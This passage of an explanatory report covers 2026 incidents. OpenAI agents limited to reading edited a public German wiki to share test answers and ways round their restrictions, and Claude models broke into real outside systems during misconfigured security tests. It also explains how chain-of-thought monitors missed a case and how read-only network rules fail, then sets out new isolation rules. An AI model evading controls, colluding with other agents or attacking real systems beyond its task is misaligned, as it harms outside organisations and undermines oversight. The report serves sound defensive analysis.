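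OpenAI also extended its monitoring of the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, which did not happen on 27 June. Under the new rules, responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

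The new controls slowed OpenAI's research. The company paused some training to strengthen its systems, and at the end of August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold.

### Edits to public wikis by agents limited to reading

Other OpenAI agents were allowed to read the web but not to post. In September 2026, Reuters reported that agents had nevertheless made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language wiki about programming, where they exchanged test answers and ways around their restrictions. Researchers interviewed by Reuters said the rule meant to allow only reading probably failed because some older sites accept edits in non-standard ways.

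Published counts of the messages differ in which sites they cover. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages on the wiki alone, posted under 3,700 names. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that the researchers found about 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined and suspected that agents had written roughly 17,000 of them. Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) reports traces of the agents on other sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher.

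The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the researchers worked from public traces and could not inspect OpenAI's network rules. If it is right, the control failed without any fault in its software. The traffic passed through the control, which could not determine what a request would do at the other end. Handley and colleagues described this problem in 2001, and it is much harder to solve for the whole web than for a single service such as Gmail. The web has conventions for read-only requests, but a network device cannot make every site follow them.

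An operator can avoid the problem by giving agents stored copies of pages, because the site then never receives the agent's request and the agent can't change anything there. But the agent can't read pages that nobody has stored, and the copies go out of date. A cache that fetches live pages on request does not give the same protection, because the agent still influences what the site receives. OpenAI's rules after the Hugging Face incident allow live fetching through its cached service only case by case, and not for high-risk work. Where a task needs live pages, the operator could allow only sites whose behaviour somebody has checked.

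According to SiliconANGLE, a moderator of DseWiki noticed the edits in June and began deleting them, but backup pages then appeared. The wiki was largely dormant, and its moderators had no reason to prepare for thousands of agents. The company running the agents had far more means to stop them than the moderators did.

SiliconANGLE reports that visitors from OpenAI's network browsed the wiki on 21 June and that the editing stopped the next day. The researchers concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story, and that OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the incident. A spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in the report on that incident.

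OpenAI classified the episode as misalignment, meaning that a model failed to follow human intentions, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such cases. It said it had in the past treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in research publications. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary procedure for investigating and disclosing such behaviour, together with six reports on incidents from the previous six months. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but did not say when.

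Late disclosure matters for network security because other companies may use the same kind of read-only rule. If OpenAI knew about the edits in June, an earlier warning would have given those companies more than two months to check their own rules.

### Anthropic's test environments with open internet access

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, which made up three incidents, a Claude model had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. In each incident, Claude had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network and was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. The machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company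 that supplied the test environments.

The intended network boundary was never in force, so Claude did not have to defeat it. The statement in the instructions was no substitute for the boundary, and may have made matters worse by giving Claude a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. A simple test from inside the environment, such as trying to open an outside website, could have exposed the mistake before the first run.

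Anthropic started its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it had reached by the time of the announcement had not detected the intrusions. Services therefore can't always be relied on to notice an attack, although Hugging Face did.

The first search was incomplete. In August, Anthropic discovered a set of records that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident in them, dating from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work. As Anthropic explains in its later assessment, the new search had two stages:

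1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%.
2. Claude reviewed those transcripts. It found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, involved a successful break-in. This is not the failure rate of the isolation, because the count leaves out runs in which a connection was open but the agent solved its task without using it. In a separate check of its internal tests, Anthropic found several configuration mistakes that models had used without compromising any system outside the sandbox.

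In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It later gave more weight to the role of the models, which had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. These views are compatible because isolation limits what a model can reach even when it reasons badly.

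Anthropic tested new monitors, which read the models' reasoning, on the July incidents. The monitors would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now follows the rules below and has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to them:

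1. By default, tests run in a sandbox without internet access. The only outside connection goes to the model itself.
2. The keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox.
3. The tester verifies this configuration before every evaluation.
4. Before the tests begin, the model tries to find a way out of the sandbox under close human supervision, and must stop and report if it succeeds.
5. The instructions define what the model may do, and a monitor ends any run that goes beyond those limits.

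The first two rules resemble SplitBench's relay. The third addresses these incidents most directly, because an operator can write the first two into a contract and still run an open environment. A user of the mail assistant can apply the same check by confirming, before connecting a mailbox, that the container can't open an unrelated website.

Isolation cannot protect tests that need the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access when the model took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's August rules did not forbid such tests of unreleased models. The company said it would work with outside testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its limits. This safeguard is less certain than a closed connection because it depends on detecting a harmful action in time.

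### Agents with their normal safeguards

The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents happened in tests where the task was to attack computer systems, without the safeguards that the companies use in their products. OpenAI's test also included many tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their shared notes. A mail assistant that can complete its task has much less reason to look for a way around network controls.

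Both companies have since estimated what their normal safeguards would have done. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software from its products made a model over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside its task. Anthropic found that the filters for one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents, and that the checks on autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two of them. The companies ran these tests themselves and based them on incidents they had already studied, so the results don't show how the safeguards would handle an unfamiliar problem.

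Newer models also behaved better in Anthropic's simulation of a misconfigured test, but they still need isolation. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their rate on real systems could differ.

The wiki incident is somewhat closer to ordinary use. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes the agents as doing some kind of web research test. Agents can therefore get around a network rule even when nobody has asked them to attack anything. But these agents were still in training or testing, and nobody has published how many similar agents had the same access and used it only to read pages.
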